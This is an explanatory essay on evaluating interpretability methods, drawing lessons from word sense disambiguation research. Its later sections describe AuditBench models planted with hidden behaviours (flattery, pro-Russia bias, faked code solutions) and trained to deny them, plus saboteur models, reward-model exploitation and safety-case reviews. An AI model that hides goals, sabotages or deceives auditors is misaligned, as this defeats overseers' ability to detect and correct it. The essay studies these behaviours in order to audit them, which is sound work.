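Researchers usually compare SAEs that differ in one setting, so Chanin also trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each with three seeds. For each of 34 scores, he split the variance into differences between variants, differences between seeds, and changes from one checkpoint to the next. He counted a score as clearly distinguishing the variants if differences between them made up more than 20% of its variance, a threshold that fewer than one in a thousand simulations of pure noise exceeded.

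Only seven scores passed. Three measure reconstruction, one counts the features still in use, two come from different settings of the 113-task probing test, and one is a RAVEL score. The RAVEL score's inclusion is doubtful because the variants accounted for 25% of its variance and the seeds for 26%. With three seeds per variant, an ordinary *F*-test gives a ratio of about 3 × 0.25 / 0.26, or 2.9, which is below the roughly 4.1 needed for significance. Both probing scores pass that test comfortably.

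The rankings of these similar SAEs were also almost unrelated from one score to another, with an average correlation of 0.08. When Karvonen and colleagues introduced SAEBench, they argued that the best SAE depends on the task and declined to combine their results into a single number. On that view, rankings should sometimes differ between tests, but this does not explain why a different SAE ranked first on the standard SCR score with each training seed.

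A steady test can also miss serious faults. Chanin shuffled the dictionary entries of a published SAE, so that each feature pointed in the wrong direction. The probing and description scores did not change beyond their usual noise, because those tests depend only on when features are active. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR fell from 0.21 to about zero. A benchmark made up only of the steadiest tests would have scored the shuffled SAE about the same as the original, so replacing SCR and TPP will require another test that uses the dictionary entries.

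### Maintaining a benchmark

A private test set, such as MIB's, makes tuning harder because entrants never see the answers, but it also makes errors in those answers harder for outsiders to find. Philippov and colleagues could correct WSD labels because earlier researchers had published the sentences and labels. An organiser could get some of both benefits by keeping a test set private for a fixed period, then publishing it for audit when a new one replaces it.

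Frozen versions prevent corrections from silently changing old results. The lexEN researchers will publish any revision as a separate version, each with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When better training reversed their finding about absorption, Karvonen and colleagues kept the December 2024 and January 2025 results as separate releases, so readers can still see the results behind the earlier claim.

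lexEN also contains a canary, a unique string of text that should appear nowhere else. If a language model can reproduce the string, it has probably seen the test data in training. The check works only if the model repeats the string exactly, and a model may have learned the labels without it. Philippov and colleagues offer other evidence against memorisation, namely that models mostly agreed with corrected labels that did not exist when developers trained them. This is weaker than it looks for GPT-5.5. If it had memorised a wrong label, it would not have disputed that label, and the item would probably never have reached the reviewers. For interpretability benchmarks a canary has a further limit, since it reveals something about the model under study and nothing about whether researchers tuned their method to the test.

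Stored outputs are more widely useful. SenseBench, the public leaderboard for lexEN, keeps every prompt and response, along with the model version and date. Whenever someone changes the code, an automatic check recalculates the scores from the stored responses. The records also include details missing from the score. For example, Claude Fable 5's safety filter blocked 297 of the 4,861 items, so the researchers gave those items to Claude Opus 4.8. On the items it answered itself, Fable 5 scored 95.3%, almost the same as the published 95.2%. An interpretability benchmark could store each method's circuits or feature activations, so that organisers could later apply a better metric without asking every team to run its method again.

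SenseBench reports a confidence interval for each score and the range of ranks a model might occupy if the test had used different items. The intervals cover only the error from sampling items. GPT-5.5's interval runs from 95.0% to 96.2%, but correcting 211 labels had raised its score on the same items by 3.8 points. Resampling test items would also miss other sources of error for SAEs. In Chanin's experiment with similar SAE variants, training seeds accounted for 71% of the variance in one of the probing scores, and an interval calculated from a single trained SAE would include none of that variance.

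## Tests with planted answers

Researchers can sometimes build a test case themselves so that they know the right answer from the start. This method, called planted ground truth, helps when nobody knows the answers to real cases, because auditing a test set cannot supply them. WSD researchers began using it in 1992, and interpretability researchers now use it too. In both fields, the main worry is that a planted case may be easier than a real one.

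### Banana-door

Manning and Schütze (1999), in *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing*, explain the method with the words *banana* and *door*. A researcher replaces every occurrence of either word in a large collection of text with an artificial word, or pseudoword, *banana-door*. A program then has to decide which word each sentence originally contained, and the original text serves as the answer key. William Gale, Kenneth Church and David Yarowsky proposed pseudowords in 1992, as did Hinrich Schütze.

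Pseudowords need no annotators, so a researcher can make as many test items as the text allows. Yarowsky (1993), in *One Sense Per Collocation*, also valued their "fully reliable ground truth". One of his examples merged *guerrilla* and *reptile*, which have clearly different meanings in English, but he thought it quite possible that some other language uses one word for both.

Yarowsky tested whether a neighbouring word nearly always goes with a single sense, using pseudowords and four other kinds of ambiguity, including hand-labelled words such as *bass* (the fish or the instrument) and English words with two French translations. The results were similar for all five. However, he studied only broad distinctions, roughly those that usually have different translations in a foreign language. Pseudowords therefore seemed to be a fair substitute for words with clearly separate senses, like *pike*,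 but he did not compare them with words whose senses are closer, like *application*.

In 2001, Tanja Gaustad ran the same program with the same settings on real words from Senseval-1 and on random pseudowords. Otrusina and Smrz report in *A New Approach to Pseudoword Generation* that accuracy was 8–20% higher on the pseudowords. Gaustad concluded that pseudowords could not replace tests on real ambiguous words.

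In *Category-Based Pseudowords*, Nakov and Hearst attribute the gap to how researchers choose the words. Two random words usually have unrelated meanings and appear in different contexts, whereas the senses of a real word are often related. "Application", for example, can mean a form or the process of applying, and both senses can appear with much the same vocabulary. Labeling errors probably contribute to the gap too, since the labels on real words contain some and a pseudoword's answer key is exact. The comparisons did not separate these two effects.

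### Pseudowords with related senses

Nakov and Hearst tried to make pseudowords more realistic by using a medical thesaurus that sorts terms into categories. They looked for pairs of categories that real ambiguous words belong to, then merged unambiguous words from the same two categories. *Eye*, for example, is both a body region and a sense organ, and one of their pseudowords merged *thumb* with *pupils*.

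Nakov and Hearst compared pseudowords with 217 ambiguous abbreviations, such as ED, which can stand for "eating disorders" or "elemental diet". With the widest context, their program scored 81.9% on random pseudowords, 78.0% on the abbreviations and 75.3% on category-based pseudowords. They had predicted that the abbreviations would fall between the two kinds of pseudoword. But two phrases share an abbreviation mostly by accident, so abbreviations are probably easier to disambiguate than ordinary ambiguous words, and the experiment does not show how well pseudowords imitate ordinary ambiguous words.

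Later researchers modelled particular words sense by sense. *A Large-Scale Pseudoword-Based Evaluation Framework* (Pilehvar and Navigli, 2014) models the noun *coke* by merging *fuel*, *coca cola* and *cocaine*. For each sense, their program ranks WordNet's entries by how closely they are connected to that sense, then picks the highest-ranked word that has only one meaning and occurs at least 1,000 times in a large collection of news text.

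This paper and the one by Otrusina and Smrz tested pseudowords against the same 20 Senseval-3 nouns, with matching numbers of training and test sentences for each sense.

| Test words | Accuracy in Otrusina and Smrz | Recall in Pilehvar and Navigli |
|---|---|---|
| Random pseudowords | 66.0% | 78.8% |
| Pseudowords modelled on each noun's senses | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Real nouns | 60.2% | 73.3% |
| Pseudowords with the closest possible senses | 58.6% | Not tested |

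The two papers used different programs, and the first column is a simple average over the nouns, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. In both columns, modelling the senses removed more than half the gap between random pseudowords and real nouns.

The averages hide large errors on individual words. In Pilehvar and Navigli's study, the overall gap was about 2 points, but the typical difference between a noun and its pseudoword was 6.5 points. On *sort*, the program scored 68% on the real noun and 88% on the pseudoword. Across the 20 nouns, scores on real words and their pseudowords correlated at 0.74, against an average of 0.54 for random pseudowords. A researcher could therefore use the modelled pseudowords to estimate roughly how hard a set of words is, but not to predict the score on a particular word.

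Some senses have no good substitute. The pseudoword for *green* includes *central park*, *labor leader* and *max*. For *donor*, the program chose *philanthropist* and *benefactor*, although the second sense of *donor* is a person who gives blood or an organ. In general, the more closely a pseudoword has to imitate a real word, the more it depends on the dictionary that pseudowords were meant to make unnecessary.

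### Activations built from known features

The closest counterpart in interpretability is a set of artificial activations. Researchers have long used small ones to test SAEs, often with fewer than ten features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a standard version with 16,384 features. It makes each activation as follows:

1. Give every feature a fixed direction in a space of 768 dimensions. With far more features than dimensions, the directions have to overlap a little.
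2. Choose which features are active. The most common feature has a probability of about 0.4 and the rarest about 0.0005, and some features tend to occur together.
3. Apply a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of the same parent can be active. A parent could stand for "animal", for instance, and its children for "dog" and "bird".
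4. Give each active feature a strength *c*, multiply its direction *d* by that strength, and add up the results:

*a* = Σ *c*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + *b*

where *b* is a constant. About 34 features are active at a time. The SAE receives only *a*, while the researchers know every *c* and *d*.

The recommended SAE has 4,096 dictionary entries, a quarter as many as there are features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that real models also have more features than any SAE has entries. They compare the entries with the features' true directions and use F1 to measure how well each entry's activity matches that of its closest feature.

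The best type of SAE, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Ordinary probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was available in the activations. With more entries allowed to be active at once, the SAEs missed fewer features but produced more false alarms.

The most informative result concerns Matching Pursuit SAEs, which take the entry that best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat on what is left. They reconstructed activations better than any other type but recovered the true features poorly. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and the other SAEs' reconstruction got worse. Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved while its match with the true features declined, evidently because it used accidental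 overlaps between directions. Nobody could run this experiment on a language model, where the true features are unknown and researchers can't control how much they overlap.

### Whether the artificial test is easier

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test. SAEs are built on the assumption that features are directions that add together, which is true of this data. If an SAE design fails even here, they argue, it is unlikely to work on a real model. WSD researchers described pseudowords as giving an upper bound on accuracy. Both terms imply that the artificial case is easier, so a good score on it is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on the real one.

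The argument is convincing if the artificial data is easier in every way that matters, which is hard to establish. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features a real model has, how much they overlap or how strongly they correlate. They set the overlap to roughly what they would expect if Gemma 2 2B had a billion features. If the model has far fewer, the benchmark is harder in this respect, but the difference may be modest, since a million features in random directions would still have an overlap of about 0.11, compared with 0.15 in the benchmark. Real features may also not point in random directions. A model could learn to keep features that often occur together further apart, which would make them easier to separate than the artificial ones.

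The benchmark reproduces several findings from real models, which the researchers cite as evidence that their results carry over. Matryoshka SAEs do well despite poor reconstruction, two other leading designs perform almost identically, and probes outperform SAEs. This is reassuring, but part of the earlier evidence for Matryoshka SAEs came from SCR and TPP, the two tests that Chanin advised abandoning after auditing SAEBench.

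A benchmark with a hierarchy might also favour Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general concepts before specific ones. The overall pattern held when the researchers varied the depth of the hierarchy and several other settings. However, standard SAEs recovered the true directions best when the strengths of active features varied a lot. The winner can therefore depend on the amount of variation in these strengths, which nobody knows how to set realistically.

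The planted features also have no meaning that can be put into words, so, as Chanin notes, they can't be used to test automatic descriptions. Researchers therefore can't use the benchmark to check whether a feature labelled "deception" represents deception.

### Networks trained to contain a circuit

For circuits, researchers can plant an answer by writing a small program and making a network carry it out. The tool Tracr translates such a program directly into weights, but these look very different from the weights that ordinary training produces. For InterpBench, released in 2024, Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues trained the networks instead. The benchmark's 17 models include one for the indirect object task.

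Suppose the program adds three numbers by first adding two of them and then adding the third. The researchers assign each step to a particular part of the network and train it to meet three requirements:

- It gives the right answer. For 2 + 3 + 4, the answer is 9.
- It responds to swaps as the program would. If the researchers copy the part that holds the first sum from a run on 5 + 1 + 7, the network should now calculate 6 + 4 and answer 10.
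- It does not rely on the remaining parts. If the researchers copy one of those from another run, the answer should still be 9.

The training objective is a weighted sum of the errors on each requirement. The third requirement was added after Gupta and colleagues found that networks could meet the first two while using parts that had no assigned role.

Even with the third requirement, the planted answer is less certain than a pseudoword's. Evan, a researcher who extended the method with Garriga-Alonso, noticed that InterpBench overwrites only one unused part at a time. Two of these parts might do the same work, so overwriting either one alone would change nothing. Evan's version overwrites each unused part with a probability of 50%, so any two are overwritten together a quarter of the time. The concern was speculative, but the researchers know the circuit only as well as their interventions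 can check it. If a method finds an unexpected connection, the method could be wrong, or the training could have failed to remove that connection.

MIB includes a test on InterpBench, and its results differ from those on ordinary models. In the scores published by Arad and colleagues, random rankings got 0.44 and five established methods got between 0.71 and 0.81, so higher scores are evidently better. An attribution method that was among the best on ordinary models scored lowest of the five. A simpler method, which estimates the effect of replacing activations with their average, scored 0.78, but its CMD was worse than the first method's in 10 of 11 combinations of ordinary model and task.

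This does not prove that InterpBench is unrealistic, because CMD measures whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, not whether a method finds the planted connections. The CMD test also relies on counterfactual prompts, which suits the first method better than one based on averages. But anyone who chose between these two methods by their InterpBench scores would probably have chosen the worse one for the other tasks. No team in the 2025 competition reported an InterpBench score, so there is no evidence on whether their improvements would appear there.

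### Language models with a hidden behaviour

A safety reviewer is more interested in whether a method can find an unwanted behaviour in a full-sized language model. To test this, researchers finetune an ordinary model on examples of a chosen behaviour, such as stating a particular false fact. They may also train it to deny the behaviour. Other people, or AI agents, then try to discover what the researchers planted. AuditBench is a collection of such models.

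Such models may be unusually easy to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and the finetuned model on the same text, which was unrelated to the finetuning, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The differences on just the first few words revealed much about the finetuning. Adding the average difference to the model's activations as it wrote made its text resemble the finetuning data. An AI agent with access to these results was much better at working out the purpose of the finetuning than agents that could only question the model.

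A model trained on one narrow subject seems to carry a trace of it even when processing unrelated text. This is a little like the pseudoword *banana-door*, where almost any nearby word reveals the original word. A behaviour that emerged gradually over a long and varied training run might leave no such trace, and an auditor might not have a suitable earlier model to subtract.

The same paper offers a partial remedy. Its researchers suspected that the models had overfitted to their narrow finetuning data, and found that mixing in ordinary text largely removed the traces. So the problem comes from how researchers usually plant behaviours, and does not affect every planted behaviour equally. Too much ordinary text could also weaken the behaviour itself. Anyone using this remedy therefore needs to check that the model still shows the behaviour, since otherwise an auditor who finds nothing may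 be right.

But removing one known trace does not make a model realistic. WSD researchers could measure how far pseudowords differed from real words because they had labelled examples of both. Interpretability researchers have few naturally occurring hidden behaviours whose causes they know, so they cannot yet measure how far planted behaviours differ from natural ones. They can at least plant the same behaviour in several ways and report each result separately. If a method finds a behaviour after narrow finetuning but misses it when the training data is mixed, the first score mostly measured the method's ability to detect the trace.

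### Interpreting a pass or a failure

A pass shows that a method can find a planted answer under the conditions of the test. If a method has never found a known answer, a negative result from it deserves little trust. But the success rate on planted answers does not estimate how often the method would succeed on natural cases. Random pseudowords overstated accuracy by 5 or 6 points in the two experiments on Senseval-3 nouns, and there is no reason to expect the error for hidden behaviours to be as small.

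A failure is usually stronger evidence than a success, if the researchers have confirmed that the planted behaviour or circuit is there. It still does not prove that the method would fail on real cases, because an artificial case can be harder than the real one. In Pilehvar and Navigli's experiment, random pseudowords were easier than real words overall, but the program did better on the real word for 7 of the 20 nouns, including *arm*, *bank* and *interest*.

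Researchers can make a failure more informative by changing one property of the planted case at a time. Matching Pursuit's recovery of features got worse as the overlap increased, while its reconstruction improved. This trend is harder to dismiss than a poor result at one arbitrary setting, and it gives researchers a specific weakness to look for in other SAEs with similarly flexible encoders.

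## Tests inside a task someone needs done

A program can do well at disambiguation without being useful for anything else. Researchers had long expected WSD to improve search engines and machine translation, so some built WSD programs into those systems and measured the result. Interpretability researchers have begun to run similar tests, in which they give their tools to an AI agent that has to find out what is wrong with a model.

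### Search

Sanderson's *Word Sense Disambiguation and Information Retrieval* describes a news service whose users searched for "major" when John Major became British prime minister. They also got articles that used the word as an adjective or a military rank. Disambiguation ought to help, but search results got worse when Ellen Voorhees applied a WSD program to five document collections. She did not have reliable accuracy figures for the program, so it was unclear whether it had made too many mistakes or search does not benefit from disambiguation at all.

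In 1994, Sanderson used pseudowords to distinguish between these explanations, working with 22,173 Reuters news reports that people had labelled by subject. Sanderson generated a query for each subject from half of the reports, then measured how well a search system found reports on that subject in the other half.

Merging all the words into pairs made little difference. Even merging them in groups of ten, which reduced about 40,000 distinct words to 4,000, did surprisingly little harm unless the query had only one or two words. In a longer query, the other words resolve most of the ambiguity. For example, a document that matches *mammal*, *flying*, *vampire* and *bat* is unlikely to be about sports equipment.

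Sanderson then merged words in groups of five and simulated a WSD program that recovered the original words with a chosen accuracy. At 75% accuracy, search results were worse than with the ambiguity left in. At 90% they were about the same, with a small improvement for queries of one or two words. This is probably because a wrong answer hurts search results more than no answer. If the program labels *bat* as sports equipment where it means the animal, a search for the animal will miss that occurrence, whereas the plain word would have matched.

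The best systems in the first two English lexical samples fell well short of 90%, so by this standard they were not ready for use in search. But 90% is not a general threshold, because random pseudowords combine unrelated meanings. In a 2005 simulation that treated related and unrelated senses separately, Stokoe found that accuracy as low as 55% could improve search when the senses were related. Sanderson reviewed this research in *Retrieving with good sense* (2000) and reported that most attempts to improve search had failed, although they had given researchers a better idea of when disambiguation might help.

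### Translation

Translation looked more promising, since a translator often has to choose between senses. In *Word Sense Disambiguation vs. Statistical Machine Translation*, Carpuat and Wu (2005) tested whether WSD helped a Chinese–English translation system trained on about a million sentence pairs. They added a WSD program based on the winner of the Senseval-3 Chinese task. The program could disambiguate 20 Chinese words using senses from the HowNet dictionary, and they converted each sense into its English equivalents.

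The researchers combined the WSD program with the translator in two ways. In one, the translator had to choose from English words that matched the sense the program had picked. In the other, it translated the sentence normally, and the researchers then replaced its translation of the ambiguous word with one that matched that sense. They measured quality with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences a translation shares with human translations. On 175 sentences, the translator scored 13.1 out of 100 by itself and between 12.3 and 12.5 with the WSD program.

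The program sometimes chose a better word and still lowered the score. For one Chinese word, it correctly chose "impact" over the translator's "shock", but the translator had not learned how to use "impact" in a sentence and produced "against Japan for peace constitution impact". Carpuat and Wu had found in separate work that dedicated WSD programs were significantly more accurate than the translator at choosing senses, so they suspected that the design of translation systems might be at fault.

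Two groups reported improvements in 2007, after changing how they built the program in. Chan, Ng and Chiang (2007), in *Word Sense Disambiguation Improves Statistical Machine Translation*, replaced the dictionary senses with English phrases that the translator had itself extracted from translated text. They also let the translator weigh the program's opinion against other evidence. The system gives each possible translation a score

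*w* = ∏ φᵢ^λᵢ

where each φᵢ is one piece of evidence, such as how fluent the English is, and λᵢ is its weight. Chan and colleagues added two pieces of evidence from the WSD program, and set all the weights by maximising BLEU on separate sentences.

The program's probabilities had a weight of about 0.105, so if it gave one translation eight times the probability of another, the first translation's score was multiplied by 8^0.105, or about 1.24. The fluency model had a weight of about 0.194, so if it gave the second translation more than about three times the probability of the first, the second would win, other things being equal. The translator could therefore reject a word that it could not fit into a fluent sentence, whereas in 2005 it had to accept the program's choice.

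Carpuat and Wu (2007), in *Improving Statistical Machine Translation using Word Sense Disambiguation*, made similar changes and went further. Their program covered every phrase the translation system could translate, whatever its length, and was trained on that system's own training text, so it needed no hand-labelled senses.

| Experiment | Senses | BLEU without WSD | BLEU with WSD |
|---|---|---|---|
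| Carpuat and Wu, 2005 | HowNet dictionary | 13.1 | 12.3–12.5 |
| Chan and colleagues, news | The translator's own phrases, up to two Chinese words | 29.7 | 30.3 |
| Carpuat and Wu, 2007, news | The translator's own phrases, any length | 20.4 | 20.9 |
| Carpuat and Wu, 2007, three sets of travel phrases | The translator's own phrases, any length | 42.2, 41.5, 49.9 | 42.4, 42.0, 51.1 |

The gains were small, but those on news text were statistically significant in both studies. Carpuat and Wu also found improvements on seven other measures of translation quality. In one example, the original system translated a question about paying on a bus as "Please get on the bus?". The new system translated it as "I buy a ticket on the bus?", which kept the reference to paying.

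The length of the phrases seems to have mattered. In *How Phrase Sense Disambiguation outperforms Word Sense Disambiguation for Statistical Machine Translation* (2007), Carpuat and Wu compared the phrase version with one that disambiguated only single words. The single-word version slightly lowered BLEU on all three sets of travel phrases and had inconsistent effects on the other measures. The researchers also had to connect the two versions to the translator in different ways, so phrase length may not explain the whole difference.

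Carpuat and Wu argue that the redesigned component was still doing WSD. Its classifiers and context clues came from their Senseval system, but it no longer used the dictionary or the hand-labelled sentences, and it could treat two English synonyms as different senses. The positive results are therefore good evidence for the methods developed for the competitions, but much weaker evidence for the sense inventories. The results also fit Kilgarriff's view that a list of senses has to suit a purpose.

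### Substitutes instead of senses

A test can work without a sense inventory and still be much simpler than a whole application. For SemEval-2007 Task 10, Diana McCarthy and Roberto Navigli asked systems to replace a word in a sentence with another that kept the meaning. *Clever* would be a good substitute for *bright* in "she is a bright student", but not in "a bright lamp". Human annotators wrote their own substitutes for each sentence, and a system earned more credit for a substitute that more of them chose. If three people wrote *clever* and two wrote *intelligent*, a system that answered *clever* would get 3/5 under the main scoring rule.

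Asking systems to suggest substitutes for a word avoids arguments about where one sense ends and another begins. A system could use any dictionary, or none, without losing points. But a good substitute gets no credit if no annotator thought of it. The task also measures agreement with annotators, so it cannot show whether a better score would help someone search or translate.

### An agent that audits models

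In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools by how useful they were in an audit. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. In each group of four, two models learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half and, for the rest, a stronger one that also penalised examples of confessions.

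The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In all 13 configurations it could chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every model.

Some tools only change how the agent prompts the model. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply. With user sampling, the model writes a message as if it were the user, and with text completion it continues a piece of text outside the chat format. In the "scaffolded" versions of these three tools, another language model writes and runs many varied prompts, then gives the agent the results. Other tools read or alter the model's activations. They include SAEs, steering, and activation oracles,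 which are language models trained to describe activations in words.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

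The tools that work on a model's internals helped mainly with the easier models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training against confessing. They lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model.

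SAEs did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which had shown it features related to AI governance. But activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion in 15 each. This model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used while developing the tools. All 12 had the weaker protection, so some of the tools' advantage on easier models could come from having been tuned on those 12.

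In another case, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped. When scaffolded user sampling made the model write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs across two models.

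The agent gets ten guesses, and there are only 14 possible answers. Anyone who knew the published list could name ten of the behaviours without querying the audited model and succeed on 40 of the 56 models, or 71%, which is better than the best tool. The original agent did not have the list, but an agent built on a newer model might have learned it in training. Future users of AuditBench should therefore report how well their agent guesses without access to the audited model.

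AuditBench also doesn't penalize wrong guesses, whereas a real auditor who raises false alarms wastes people's time. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included harmless models in their test. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the two harmless ones. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the saboteurs had no training in concealment, but AuditBench could include harmless models in the same way.

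### Evidence that the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by running each tool on a model and asking a language model whether the output contained information that would identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

One problem was that the agent underused good tools or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never tried it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have produced anyway. Scaffolding helped because the auxiliary model generated varied prompts, which the agent had not done on its own.

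Tools could also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. The overall success rate does not show that Petri helped the agent find models that deferred to users' mistakes (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17) but made it worse at finding those with strong views on animal welfare (37, compared with 60).

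The third explanation is that recognising evidence is easier than working out what it means. For the model that faked solutions to programming problems, the SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. A judge who knows the answer can see that this is relevant, but the agent didn't know it and asked general questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, Petri's summaries accurately described how a model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

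This last problem affects many tests of interpretability tools, because the researchers judging a tool's output usually know what they planted. A list of 50 features may seem informative to them but be nearly useless to someone who has to guess which one matters.

### An audit where interpretability tools mattered

Earlier work by Anthropic, published in July 2025, was more encouraging about interpretability. Its investigator agent found the hidden goal of a single model in 13% of runs. When many agents worked in parallel and an outer agent combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The researchers described interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data as key to success.

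The hidden goal was to exploit flaws in the reward model, which scored the model's answers during training. The model had learned about these flaws from invented documents in its training data. Four human teams had already investigated the same model. The three teams with access to the model and its training data succeeded by finding those documents, sometimes with the help of SAE features that were highly active on them. The fourth team could only chat with the model and failed.

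The AuditBench agent had no access to training data, so its SAE tool could only show features active on 50 general questions. This makes an SAE much harder to use, because nothing in the questions points to the hidden behaviour. According to notes on *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Boyer, 2025), the agent in that paper seemed to need either the data search or the interpretability tools. It was far less successful when the interpretability tools covered the data from all three stages of training. Interpretability may therefore have helped partly because the agent was looking in roughly the right place.

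The 2025 result also comes from only one model, and the researchers developed their agent on the same problem they tested it on, which they acknowledge may make the result unrepresentative. That model had been trained on documents, and in AuditBench the internal tools helped mainly on document-trained models, so the two sets of results are compatible. To find out how much the training data matters, researchers could give the AuditBench agent a tool for searching that data and compare its success with and without an SAE.

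### Judging methods only by their use

One reason to judge interpretability methods by their use is that an auditor needs to find the problem, and a method that scores well on other tests may not help. Tests of use also avoid the dispute over which features are the true ones, since the auditor only has to describe the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues call this kind of research pragmatic, and contrast it with ambitious interpretability, which aims for a complete understanding of a model's mechanisms. There is still little evidence about human users. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes what its authors believe is the first study of whether SAE features help people with a practical task.

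The main objection to these tests is that a good method can fail because someone built it into the application badly. The translation experiments support this, although the 2007 researchers changed the senses and the training data as well as the connection to the translator. AuditBench provides a more direct comparison. Text completion alone gave the agent no advantage, but the success rate rose to 58% when an auxiliary model wrote the prompts. If Sheshadri and colleagues had tested only the first version, they might have concluded that text completion was useless for auditing. They expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents become more capable, so a tool's usefulness may also change with the agent.

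However, a method's defenders can blame poor integration for any failure. Sanderson's experiment suggests how to test this excuse. Sanderson simulated a WSD program and varied its accuracy to measure how much search would benefit from a better one. In 2005, Carpuat and Wu wanted to run a similar test by giving the translation system the correct senses, but they couldn't because no collection of sentences had both labelled senses and several reference translations.

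AuditBench's designers know what they planted, so they could run this test by replacing the SAE's output with a short list of features that includes an accurate clue, then gradually adding irrelevant features. If the agent failed even with the short list, they would need to improve the agent or the way it receives clues. If it succeeded with the short list but failed with the SAE's real output, the SAE would be the more likely problem.

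Success in an application is also limited evidence that a tool is accurate. An inaccurate label such as "AI governance" could still lead the agent to ask the right question, and the model's answers would then confirm the behaviour. That is enough for finding a problem, but an audit that finds nothing has no such confirmation, so a benchmark for tools used to rule out problems also needs to measure their accuracy directly.

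## Interpretability evidence in safety cases and risk reports

AI developers have begun to cite an audit's failure to find problems as evidence that a model is safe. In four reports published between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own initiative, for example by sabotaging safety research. The company makes almost no use of interpretability in the first report but cites it as evidence in later ones.

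### Claims, evidence and defeaters

The author of a safety case starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. An argument that relies on interpretability might run like this:

1. The model will not sabotage safety research, because it has no hidden goal that would lead it to.
2. It has no such goal, because researchers searched its activations for one and found nothing.
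3. The search would probably have found a hidden goal, because the same method found similar goals in models where other researchers had planted them.

The third step is easy to leave out because the first two sound like a complete argument. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether a search found nothing because the model is safe or because the search was poor.

Reviewers test a safety case by looking for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail. Some defeaters, such as a transcript of the model tampering with an experiment, contradict the claim itself. Others give reviewers reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the developer had trained the model against the same detector that researchers later used in their search, the model might have learned to avoid that detector, and finding nothing would be weak evidence for the claim. The developer has to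 answer each defeater with new evidence or accept it as a remaining doubt.

An outside review exposed a weakness of this sort in the earliest report, a pilot on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) argued that Opus 4 could not reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks, partly because its written reasoning tended to show what it was doing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked how training had affected that reasoning. Its questions uncovered internal miscommunications, and Anthropic acknowledges that training probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. Anthropic kept the claim, which also had other support, but moved away from this training practice in newer models.

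Reviewers can also reject an argument without rejecting its conclusion. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February 2026 conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. The risk may still have been very low, but decision-makers could not rely on that argument to show it.

The number of defeaters a reviewer can find depends on access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions. Reviewers who see only the report can notice that a miss rate is missing, but they cannot measure it.

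### Interpretability in four reports

The 2025 pilot claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, poor at hiding what it was doing, and unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next. The evidence about goals came mainly from more than a dozen kinds of behavioural test, hundreds of hours of human conversation with the model, and monitoring. Anthropic states that it did not use interpretability tools "in any significant way", but hoped to use them in future because they might give firmer assurance that a model was not deliberately undermining its evaluations.

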